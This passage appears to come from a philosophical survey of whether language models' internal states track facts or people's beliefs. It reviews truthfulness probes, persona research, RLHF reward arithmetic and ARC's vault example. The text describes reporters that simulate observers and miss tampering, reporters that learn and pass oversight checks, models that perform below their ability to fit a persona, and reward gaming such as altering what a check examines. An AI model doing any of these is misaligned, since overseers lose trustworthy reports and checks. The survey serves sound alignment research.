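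However, the content of these articles doesn't depend on which propositions are true, so the network had no facts to track. The example also doesn't show whether the network's states are about writers or about text, because "the author is A-type" and "the article continues with propositions from set A" describe the same articles.

Product reviews are a more realistic case, since people disagree about the same product. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017. A single neuron's activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were positive or negative, and setting that activity controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. A state that tracked only a product's quality could not have predicted both praise and complaints about the same product.

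In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells janus's story of a user who asked a model a question and got a dumb answer. When the user asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, the model gave a smart answer. According to janus, the model was continuing a text both times, and the second text was about someone smarter. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* reports the opposite effect, in which a model fits the persona it simulates by performing below its ability.

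*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) applies a similar idea to chatbots. The model plays a character described in the prompt, and the conversation can extend or overwrite that description. For example, if the conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, the model may play the rejected lover.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author, and the assistant that users talk to, such as Claude, to one of the author's characters. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including nostalgebraist in *the void* (2025). On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training refines one of them. In a short statement, Anthropic describes the assistant before that later training as "pure roleplay". Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. In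 April 2026, nostalgebraist posted "subjective observations" that assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent.

Even if the assistant is a character, some of the model's states could be about the world. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may believe this too, or may know better and want the character to be wrong. An author who knows better has in mind both the actual boiling point and the character's mistake about it, and a model could likewise have a state for each.

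### Can a model predict writers without modelling the world?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as predicting what a set of cameras would show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training data, in which people write about the events online and developers collect the text, filter it and split it into tokens. On this view, a good predictor has hidden states for aspects of the world and also models how the world leads to the text.

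Hubinger and colleagues think it is implausible that larger models, at least, simulate only the author of a text. What people write depends strongly on their surroundings, so predicting their writing requires modelling those surroundings too. They expect a model to represent a writer's immediate environment in some detail and distant things more roughly, because extra detail about distant things improves prediction less.

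Writers share their surroundings, so modelling each writer's beliefs separately would be wasteful, even if a writer's words depend only on what the writer believes about those surroundings. Suppose 1,000 writers each have an opinion about the capitals of 200 countries, and each is wrong about ten. Storing every opinion takes 200,000 entries, while storing one shared list of capitals plus each writer's mistakes takes 200 + 10,000 = 10,200.

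But the shared list doesn't have to be true. If 900 of the writers think the capital of Australia is Sydney and the other 100 think it is Canberra, listing "Sydney" requires 100 exceptions instead of 900. The shortest record therefore contains the most common opinion. Storing the true capital as well would be worthwhile only if it affected the text in other ways, for example by determining where ambassadors' letters come from.

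This argument supports the claim that models have states that are not about any particular writer, but it doesn't show whether those states are about the facts or the consensus. Experiments on common mistakes can help distinguish the two possibilities.

### Common mistakes and reliable sources

In 2021, Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas recounts that all the models Lin's team studied tended to give wrong answers, and that larger models did so more often than smaller ones. We would expect this if better predictors were better at reproducing popular opinion. But a 2022 follow-up by Wei and colleagues found that truthfulness seems to rise again beyond a certain model size, as Joshi, Rando and colleagues note in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023).

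Lin and colleagues also varied the supposed author of the answers. About 38% of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed them to a careful "Professor Smith", and fewer than 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no information about the test questions, so for at least a fifth of the questions, the model could produce a true answer that it did not give with the ordinary prompt. Some of the gain may have come from denying more claims, since Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA.

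Joshi and colleagues propose that models learn a "truthful persona", a cluster of writers who tend to be right and whose texts share features. They tested this on Alpaca, a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. A probe of the model's activity at the end of a question could predict better than chance whether the coming answer would be true, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65%. Training the model on true answers to some of the questions raised its share of true answers on other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers reduced that share to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not improve it.

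Facts about blood types are unlikely to teach a model facts about the climate, so the training probably changed which kind of writer the model imitated. The model must already have contained many of the true answers. But these results don't show that the persona is about truth rather than, say, a formal style, and Joshi and colleagues leave that question open.

They also trained small transformers on equations from imaginary agents, some of whom misunderstood the operators. One agent might use a symbol for addition, for example, while another used it for subtraction. When some agents were right about nearly everything, the network predicted that a new agent of that kind would also be right about an operator that hadn't appeared in that agent's equations. The network did not clearly do this when each agent was right about different operators. But the researchers chose at random which meaning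 of each operator to call true, so although the network could learn which agents agreed with each other, nothing in the equations made their shared meaning the true one.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether pretraining favours true answers when false ones are equally common. Each maths problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. If a model only matched these frequencies, the correct solution would get half of the combined probability of the correct solution and all possible wrong ones.

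When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59%, though smaller models showed no such preference. When a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, the correct solution got about 49%, so the model did not favour it. The correct solution did beat one false rule of a different kind, so consistent errors don't always do as well as the truth. Still, popular misconceptions are more like consistent errors than random ones. For example, people who are wrong about Australia's capital mostly choose the same city.

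Models can also learn which sources to believe. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers elsewhere in the text and the other only for definitions that did not.

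The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. It later answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion weights. In one test, a tag the model had never seen worked better than the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain.

While the model answered questions, probes could not identify which tag an alias's definition had carried. This suggests that the source affected how much the model learned from a statement, but that the model did not use the source again when it answered. That would help a model pool information from the sources it had learned to rely on. But a source counted as reliable here because it agreed with the rest of the training text, so a large group of writers who shared a false theory could also count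 as reliable.

### What characters believe

Researchers can use stories to test whether a model distinguishes what is true in a story from what a character knows. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink, then asked the model what one of the people believes a container holds. If the people can't see each other, the right answer about the other person's container is "unknown".

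Prakash and colleagues worked out the steps that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a fine-tuned model, uses to answer:

1. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At each drink, it stores which person and container go with that drink.
3. When a question names a person and a container, it uses them to find whether the answer is the first or second drink, and only then retrieves the word for that drink.
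4. If the story states that one person can see the other, it uses a further marker to bring in what the other person did.

They confirmed the order by copying activity from one story to another. In the original story, the first drink mentioned was beer, the second was coffee, and the answer was "coffee". In the other story, the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied the last token's activity from the other story into the original at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", so at those layers the activity stood for "the first drink" rather than "tea". When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea".

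The model therefore stores each drink once and uses what a person did or saw to determine whether that person knows about it. It does not need a separate copy of the story for each person. But the people in these stories only lack information, and none of them holds a false belief, such as that a cup of tea contains coffee. They are also not the writer, whose beliefs a model usually has to infer from the whole text.

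Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied cases where the speaker is the model's own character. They trained probes on Gemma 3, a chatbot model, to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, even when a prompt told the model to give the opposite of the correct answer. They then replayed a conversation in which the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

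By the end of the conversation, the probes classified false answers about its subject as true, and true ones as false. They remained roughly as accurate as before on general science questions. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations change to fit the role it is playing.

The result shows that a probe for truth can partly track what a character would accept, so it may not reveal whether a model's output will reflect the facts or what some person would believe. A believer in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, so the stable science answers don't show that the model represents the facts separately from the character's opinions.

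### Does the fact or the belief come first?

A model could predict a mistake by starting from the fact and adjusting for the writer, by estimating the writer's belief directly, or by working out several answers and choosing the one that suits the writer. Joshi and colleagues found some evidence of the third method in their equation networks. Just before the answer, probes could read the true result at least 92% of the time and the false result at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of agent was writing. For the result of an unrelated operation, the corresponding figures were below 50% and below 26%.

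*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* gives evidence that recognizing an unreliable writer can depend on having already learned the relevant fact. In the paper, a small network learned the usual answer to each question within about 1,000 batches of training text. A probe could detect whether a passage was truthful only after about 7,500 batches. At about that point, the network also began to show less confidence in the usual answer after a false statement.

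The paper's analysis suggests that the network detects a false statement by comparing it with the answer it has stored. In Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, the correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. In the small network, however, the "true" answer is the most frequent one, so the stored answer could again be the consensus.

To find out whether a model uses a fact to predict a writer's mistake, we need mistakes that depend on the fact. A child who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia would write "Sydney" whichever city was the capital, so a model can predict the child's answer without knowing the capital. But a diarist whose watch is an hour slow writes "two o'clock" at three and "four o'clock" at five, so a model needs both the time and the fault in her watch to predict what she will write.

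Suppose a passage mentions that the watch is slow and contains enough clues to show that it is three o'clock. Researchers could look for one state that tracks the time and another that tracks the fault, and then edit each:

- If the model starts from the fact, changing the time from three to five should change the diarist's predicted entry from "two" to "four". It should also change what the model predicts for a neighbour whose watch is right.
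- Removing the fault should change the diarist's entry to "three" without affecting the neighbour's.
- Changing only the state for the diarist's belief should affect her entry but not the neighbour's.

Probes alone would be weaker evidence. Even if the actual time were readable at an earlier layer than the diarist's belief, the model might have used the words to work out each one separately.

If the edits had these effects, the model would be using its state for the time to predict a different belief in the diarist, so the state would not be an estimate of that belief. On a history-based theory, training could then have given the state the function of tracking the time in order to predict people who are wrong about it. For a fact like a country's capital, the test would need a capital that most writers get wrong, as Williams's test does, and a mistake that depends on the actual capital.

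## Would a model asked for facts report what it has worked out or what a person would believe?

Suppose a diarist's watch is slow, and a model predicts what she will write by working out the actual time and, from that, the time she believes it is. Someone who asks the model for the time wants the actual time, but the model could give either. Developers often train models to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge to be correct. People judge by what they believe, so this training can reward a false answer if the people judging it believe it.

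*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem using an example that involves video rather than text. The paper was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organization.

### The vault

A vault contains a diamond, a camera and many machines for stopping thieves. The machines are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs them. The system is built around a predictor that takes video from the camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many series of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

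The video could look good even though the diamond is gone, for example because someone has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. Extra cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool those too. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense have worked out what happened. Without the tampering, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal, so a predictor that ignored the tampering would have got the video wrong.

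The developers therefore add a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People watch videos and answer the same questions, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The developers train it only on scenes that people can judge confidently, and hope that it will also answer correctly about harder ones.

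Training could produce either of two procedures. The direct translator works like this:

1. It reads the part of the predictor's activity that tracks the diamond.
2. It converts this into the terms of the question. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
3. It gives the result as its answer.

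The human simulator uses the same activity differently:

1. It reads off only the actions and the video.
2. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude.
3. It gives that conclusion as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | People's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it | empty pedestal | no | no | no |
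| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photo over the camera | an obvious photo | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | what looks like the diamond | yes | no | yes |

Suppose people label 10,000 scenes like the first three, all correctly. Both procedures match every label, so training on those labels favors neither. Their answers would differ only on scenes like the fourth, which nobody can label correctly just by watching.

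### Why training may favour the simulator

If people make mistakes in labelling, the simulator scores better than the translator. Suppose ten of the 10,000 scenes contain a perfect fake and people label them "yes". The simulator matches all 10,000 labels, but the translator is marked wrong on those ten because it answers truthfully. Pretraining similarly penalizes a model for giving too little probability to "Sydney" when that is what the writer wrote.

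Christiano and colleagues think developers could reduce this problem. They could penalize an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and train a second AI system to point out how the labels might be wrong. They could also find ways to train the reporter on fewer examples. If 10,000 were enough and people got one label in 100,000 wrong, the training set would have about a 90% chance of containing no mistakes.

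Even if every training label were correct, reporting what the model has worked out and reporting what a person would believe would fit the labels equally well. Training might then favour whichever procedure is simpler or easier to find. That could be simulating a person, especially if the predictor has already learned to model people, as language models seem to do in pretraining.

Labels could also come from someone who knows more than the observer. For example, one person could operate the machines, try to fool a second person who watches the video, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator uses flaw 9, while the observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would get the scene wrong.

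But a reporter could instead simulate a more careful person who checks for all 100 flaws. Its answers would match the operator's labels and still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the reporter could then simulate the better-informed people. The predictor might still know physics they don't, because gradient descent may find useful patterns with less computation than a process that must also explain them. People could even try to adopt the model of the world that predicts the video best, but that model might contain nothing they would recognize as a diamond.

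### Penalties and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty that would make training prefer the translator when both procedures fit the labels. They test each proposal by looking for any case, however unlikely, in which it would fail. Their counterexamples show that a method is not guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice.

One proposal is to penalize complexity, but this could favor the simulator over the translator. The proposal assumes that the translator is simpler because it needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's terms and ours, while the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. The dictionary could be larger than that model. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while the imaginary people see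 only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of objects that move and collide. The translator needs the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object. With five kinds of a million cells each, it would have to store up to five million entries, whereas the simulator would need only the rules for how the objects behave, which might fit on a page.

Penalizing computation time might work better than penalizing complexity. The simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the video, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, the translator might have to read a great many of them just to look up an answer. The simulator's work depends mainly on the size of its model of a person, so it could still be faster. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive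 than the one about complexity, because training questions that require very difficult inferences might give the translator a lasting advantage.

Penalizing a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late might also help. The predictor may work out that a thief has taken the diamond before it works out the rest of the video, which the simulator needs. But the penalty fails if a thief first makes the camera permanently show the diamond and only then decides whether to steal it. What people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is, so a reporter that stops as soon as it can settle either question will answer "yes" too early.

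The translator also depends on how one particular predictor stores information, while the simulator can work with any predictor whose video it can read. Developers could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator could avoid this penalty by checking whether it is attached to the right predictor and giving nonsense answers if it is not. That check would add little complexity if the predictor had a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws might.

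The last main proposal is to compare the reporter's answers across many scenes. Suppose when the system repeatedly uses a certain part of computer memory, there is a 49% chance of tampering and, independently, a 1% chance that the system really protects the diamond. The camera then shows a diamond about half the time. People do not know that the memory matters, so they think tampering and protection each have a 1% chance. When they see the diamond, the two explanations seem equally likely, and either is enough without the other.

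Across all these scenes, the simulator would report tampering about 25% of the time and real protection about 25% of the time, but both together well under 1% of the time, compared with about 6% if the two were independent. The translator's answers would not show this pattern, so checking for it could expose the simulator. But a reporter could learn which checks people apply and adjust its answers to pass them. Christiano and colleagues argue that this would be easy, though they call their argument "very far from watertight".

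In 2021, Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. For practical use, he and his colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and distrusting a plan if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that simulates a person's beliefs misses tampering that would deceive that person, so one report of tampering can be more informative than several reassuring answers.

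### How far this is the text-or-world question

In the vault example, the video corresponds to text and the diamond to the weather. We could ask whether the predictor's states are about the video or the vault. Christiano and colleagues assume that they track the vault, and ask whether the reporter's answers are about the vault or about what an observer would believe. Suppose a perfect fake is on the pedestal and the reporter's state indicates "yes". That state is wrong if it is about the diamond, but correct if it is about what an observer would believe. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which also assumes that the AI has such a model.

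Christiano and colleagues give some informal signs that a system knows a fact. One is that a feature of its processing reliably correlates with the fact, and the system has a lower loss because of that correlation. This is close to Shea's idea of an exploited correspondence and has the same limitation. The feature that correlates with the diamond's position also correlates with how the video will continue, and either correlation can explain the lower loss.

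Another sign is that the fact has observable effects. Dalla Riva's theorem about ideal predictors suggests that a predictor needs to distinguish two situations only if they lead to different predictions. If a fake would look the same as the diamond in every later frame, whatever anyone did, the predictor could stop distinguishing the two once the thief had made the swap, and the translator would then have no information about which one was there.

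On a history-based theory, training selected the whole reporter for matching people's labels, which may suggest that its answers are about people's beliefs. But the reporter could have matched the labels by tracking the diamond, just as a language model could predict a diary by tracking the weather. If training happened to build the translator, the state it reads could have the function of tracking the diamond, whereas in the simulator the corresponding state would have the function of tracking an observer's conclusion. The 10,000 labels are the same in both cases, so we would have to look at the mechanism that training built to tell which function the state has.

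The comparison with text is imperfect because a diarist's belief about the rain helps cause the sentence, whereas an observer's belief comes after the video. The simulator reports what a person would believe even if nobody is watching. Since that belief did not cause the predictor's state, rules for choosing between near and far causes cannot select it. People's beliefs affect the reporter only through the labels used to train it.

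The translator and the simulator also give opposite answers about the fake diamond, and anyone who could examine the stone would learn which answer was right. With the weather reports, no one could tell from the output whether a state was about rain or about passages.

So the vault problem is partly about how a reporter will behave in new cases, and a theory of content does not settle that. A state whose function is to track the diamond could still fail when a thief uses a new method, as a toad's worm detector fails when it responds to cardboard. But a reporter that simulated an extremely well-informed observer might nearly always be right about the diamond, even though its answers were about what the observer would believe.

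Translation can also raise a question that doesn't involve observers. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI system that tracks viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the researchers would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the reporter should say there was no miasma. The question is more like whether the toad represents worms or food than whether it represents worms or images.

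### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers could try to avoid copying people's mistakes by finding the model's own answers without using any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do this for yes-or-no questions:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activity for each version.
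2. Subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true. For each pair, the loss is (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², where p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No".

The first term is low when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is low when at least one of them is near 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero.

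Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. When they excluded one model that had already been trained on most of the questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias towards one answer. Probes trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions before the real ones had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

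This suggests that a model's activity can contain a correct answer that its output does not give. But many of the questions were about a passage in the prompt, such as whether a film review was positive, so they tested facts about a text more than facts about the world. The method also sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true, so Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy in their tests.

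The larger problem is that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking many things besides truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every pair, although the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

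The proof shows that such probes are possible but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does on three models. In one test with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, while many of the probes identified the added word 100% of the time.

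In another test, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and included her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The probes mostly reported Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In a third test, the examples in the prompt included an explanation that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't include her answer to the final question, but nearly half the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' loss predicted her wrong answer when the text was about a company. Two simpler methods, which looked for the main groupings in the activity, usually gave the right topic.

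The second test doesn't show that these probes found a human simulator, or even an Alice simulator. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by detecting whether two words in the prompt match. If Alice thinks the review is "positive" and the prompt also ends with "positive", the words match, whether or not the model has a state about Alice's belief. The third test is better evidence of a state about her opinion because it leaves that opinion unstated.

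According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, which is the last word, but the next most prominent difference may or may not be truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency conditions to have the same problem, because a person's beliefs can be consistent too. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from states that represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each of these could meet the conditions.

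### Models trained to err

Labels can still be useful if people have reliable ones for easy questions. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe trained on such questions stays accurate when the model's output is wrong and the questions are harder. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob".

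In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given "14 + 25 = 49", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's questions and then used them on Bob's. Such a probe could have learned to detect either the right answer or what the model was about to output, since these are the same on Alice's questions and differ only on Bob's.

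The probes mostly continued to give the right answers, especially in the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a probe gives a true item a higher score than a false one. They compared each probe with a low baseline, trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and a high one, trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. It recovered 75% when trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. On these hard questions, the low baseline averaged 0.53 and the high one 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap means an accuracy of about 0.79.

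Burns and colleagues' method did much worse. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, and only 15% when trained on everything, which is closer to its intended use. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that a probe trained without labels can learn some other feature of the text.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that records how the probes at every layer usually respond to Alice's easy questions and flags responses that look unusual. It does not have to identify the right answer. Given one of Bob's hard questions and one of Alice's, it rated Bob's as more unusual 95% of the time. In the vault, a detector like this could prompt people to investigate a plan, but it would not show them what had happened to the diamond.

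These results are more encouraging for direct translation than any others described here, but they do not rule out a simulator. Alice is right about the hard questions as well as the easy ones, so a probe that tracked what Alice would say, even in Bob's contexts, would get the same score as one that tracked the truth. People watching the vault, by contrast, are right only about the easy scenes, so a closer test would use a character who answers easy questions correctly and hard ones by a false rule. Researchers could train a probe only on the easy questions, then see whether it gave the true answers or the character's mistakes on the hard ones.

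More recent evidence also suggests caution. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probes on correct labels too, but the conversation about chakras still reversed the probes' outputs on that subject. Mallen and colleagues' models had to give correct answers for Alice throughout fine-tuning, so states that tracked those answers remained useful. Such states may be less useful when a model plays a believer in chakras.

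## Does fine-tuning change what the states are about?

Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, including their mistakes. Developers who want a chatbot to give true answers have to reward something else, and they often reward answers that people prefer. If a state's content depends on what training selected it for, changing the reward might change what the state is about.

### How ratings become a reward

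Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the steps of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers choose prompts, including factual questions with only one true answer, and the model answers each prompt several times. Raters rank the answers by stated norms such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Ranking every answer by hand would cost too much, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' rankings. They then adjust the language model's weights to raise the scores the reward model gives its answers.

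The reward model gives each answer a number, r. In the usual set-up, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose raters asked for the capital of Australia prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" in 70% of comparisons. The reward model fits these comparisons best when the formula gives 0.7, which makes the gap ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of the true answer. Now suppose that for Nigeria they prefer "Lagos" to the correct answer, "Abuja", in 80% of comparisons. The gap is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 in favour of the false answer. The false answer about Nigeria gets a bigger advantage than the true answer about Australia because raters prefer it more often.

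Developers usually also penalize the language model for moving far from the probabilities it gave before. If the penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities, the best new probability for each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β).

With β = 0.25, the gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of "Canberra" by about 30, so a model that gave it 70% should now give it 98.6%. If the model gave "Abuja" and "Lagos" 50% each, the probability of "Abuja" should fall to about 0.4%. Training on raters who split 80/20 can make a model put nearly all its probability on the majority's answer, rather than copy the split as it would learn to do from pretraining on writers who disagreed in the same proportion.

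This process never compares an answer with Nigeria itself. The reward model is also a predictor, trained on raters' choices, so we could ask whether its states are about capitals or about raters.

### What do ratings select for?

Coelho Mollo and Millière say their most straightforward argument that a language model's states can be about the world is based on fine-tuning. When training rewards accurate answers, success depends on how the world is. States that help the model give true answers then persist because of the information they carry about the world. Williams similarly argues that fine-tuning on ratings selects against false answers because they are false, and that pretraining never does this. Hofweber and colleagues think this can turn a model's representations into beliefs, since truth becomes part of the standard for them.

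*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, disagrees. It argues that a pretrained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning makes them represent instead the beliefs people express in text and in their labels for the model's answers.

Cojocariu objects that it is the raters who are connected to the world. A rater reads an answer, compares it with her own beliefs and judges it, but the model receives only a number. The rater has dealt with fires and cats herself, but training only selects text that satisfies people like her.

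These views differ most clearly when the raters are wrong. Suppose that fine-tuning has left a model with a state that points to Lagos when someone asks for Nigeria's capital:

| View | What the state is about | The state that points to Lagos |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière; Williams | Nigeria | is in error, although training reinforced it |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | what people believe | is correct, if most people believe it |
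| Cojocariu | nothing in Nigeria through any connection of its own | suits the raters, who are themselves in error |

Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that training reinforced an error, just as evolution reinforced prey animals' false alarms about predators. But those false alarms survived because the same response sometimes saved an animal from a real predator. For the comparison to hold, the real capitals must similarly explain why training kept the model's state.

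The actual capitals might explain the mechanism that training builds, but the raters' opinions fit the rewards better. Suppose the raters judge answers about 200 capitals and are wrong about ten. A mechanism that finds the actual capital earns the higher reward on 190 questions, while one that finds the raters' opinion earns it on all 200. The human simulator had the same advantage in the vault example. Training might still build a mechanism that finds capitals and add the ten mistakes as exceptions, in which case the main mechanism would plausibly have the function of tracking capitals. Rewarding accuracy therefore makes such a function possible but does not guarantee it.

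Williams's claim that ratings select against false answers because they are false needs a similar qualification. If Nigeria moved its capital, the ratings would change only if the raters heard about it. The facts affect the reward only through what the raters believe, just as they affect a diary only through what the diarist believes. But raters, unlike diarists, are told to mark false answers down, and they can look things up. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* says this kind of fine-tuning aims to make the model more likely to produce outputs "labelled as true", and in the Lagos case the label is wrong.

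The view that the states are about human beliefs fits the Lagos ratings, but ratings depend on more than belief. People also tend to approve of answers that are long, assertive or flattering. If a state is about whatever matches the reward most closely, it should be about approval, or even about which button the rater presses. The belief view therefore faces the same distality problem with raters as with writers. Its defenders need a principle to explain why a state is about the rater's belief, rather than the approval and button press that the belief leads to. The same principle might equally imply that the state is about the capital rather than the belief.

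The states may also have been about beliefs before fine-tuning, since writers' beliefs shaped the pretraining text and tracking them helped the model predict it. Someone who thinks fine-tuning made the states about beliefs could answer that pretraining scored only words, while a rater scores what the words mean to her.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can deal competently with the world, at least in the sense of understanding it, without having states about the world. If so, a model whose states were all about human beliefs could still understand Nigerian politics.

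Cojocariu's point that only a number reaches the model is not decisive, because natural selection gave the toad's ancestors hardly more information: each either left offspring or didn't. His stronger point is that a toad that misses worms goes hungry, so the animal that represents the worms is also the one that needs them. A language model needs nothing from Nigeria, and someone else sets the standard it has to meet.

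But a standard set by someone else can still produce states about the world, though training may instead select for states that track the person who set it. Suppose a handler trains a dog to find drugs by hiding a packet in one of ten suitcases and feeding the dog when it sits beside the right one. The dog has no use for drugs, and the handler decides what counts as success, yet it seems natural to say that the dog's state is about the drug or its smell. But if the handler leans forward whenever the dog nears the right suitcase, the dog may learn to watch the handler instead.

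Cojocariu could reply that the dog smells the drug, while the model receives only text. That is a different objection, which would apply equally without raters. He supports it with a story about settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" to mean somewhere deadly, but the model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on their writing. He concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world rather than with the world itself.

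The story shows that the model is out of date. But on a history-based theory, later changes don't alter what a state was selected for, as in the Warsaw case. The model's advice could come from a state that is about the air outside and is wrong on Mars.

### Rewards that a program or a machine can check

Developers also train models on tasks where a program or a machine can check the result. What has to be true for the model to earn the reward then depends on the check:

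| Source of the reward | What has to be true | How a failure can still earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | raters, or a network that imitates them, prefer the answer | raters believe a false answer or find it convincing |
| Tests of a program | the program gives the expected output for each test input | the program fails on inputs that nobody tested |
| Stored answers to maths problems | the model's final answer matches the stored one | the working is wrong, or the model guessed |
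| A proof checker | every step follows from the starting assumptions | the formal statement isn't the one people had in mind |
| Tasks on a computer | the files or records end up as the task requires | the model alters what the check looks at |
| Tasks for a robot | a sensor or a person registers that the object is in place | the object only looks as if it is in place |

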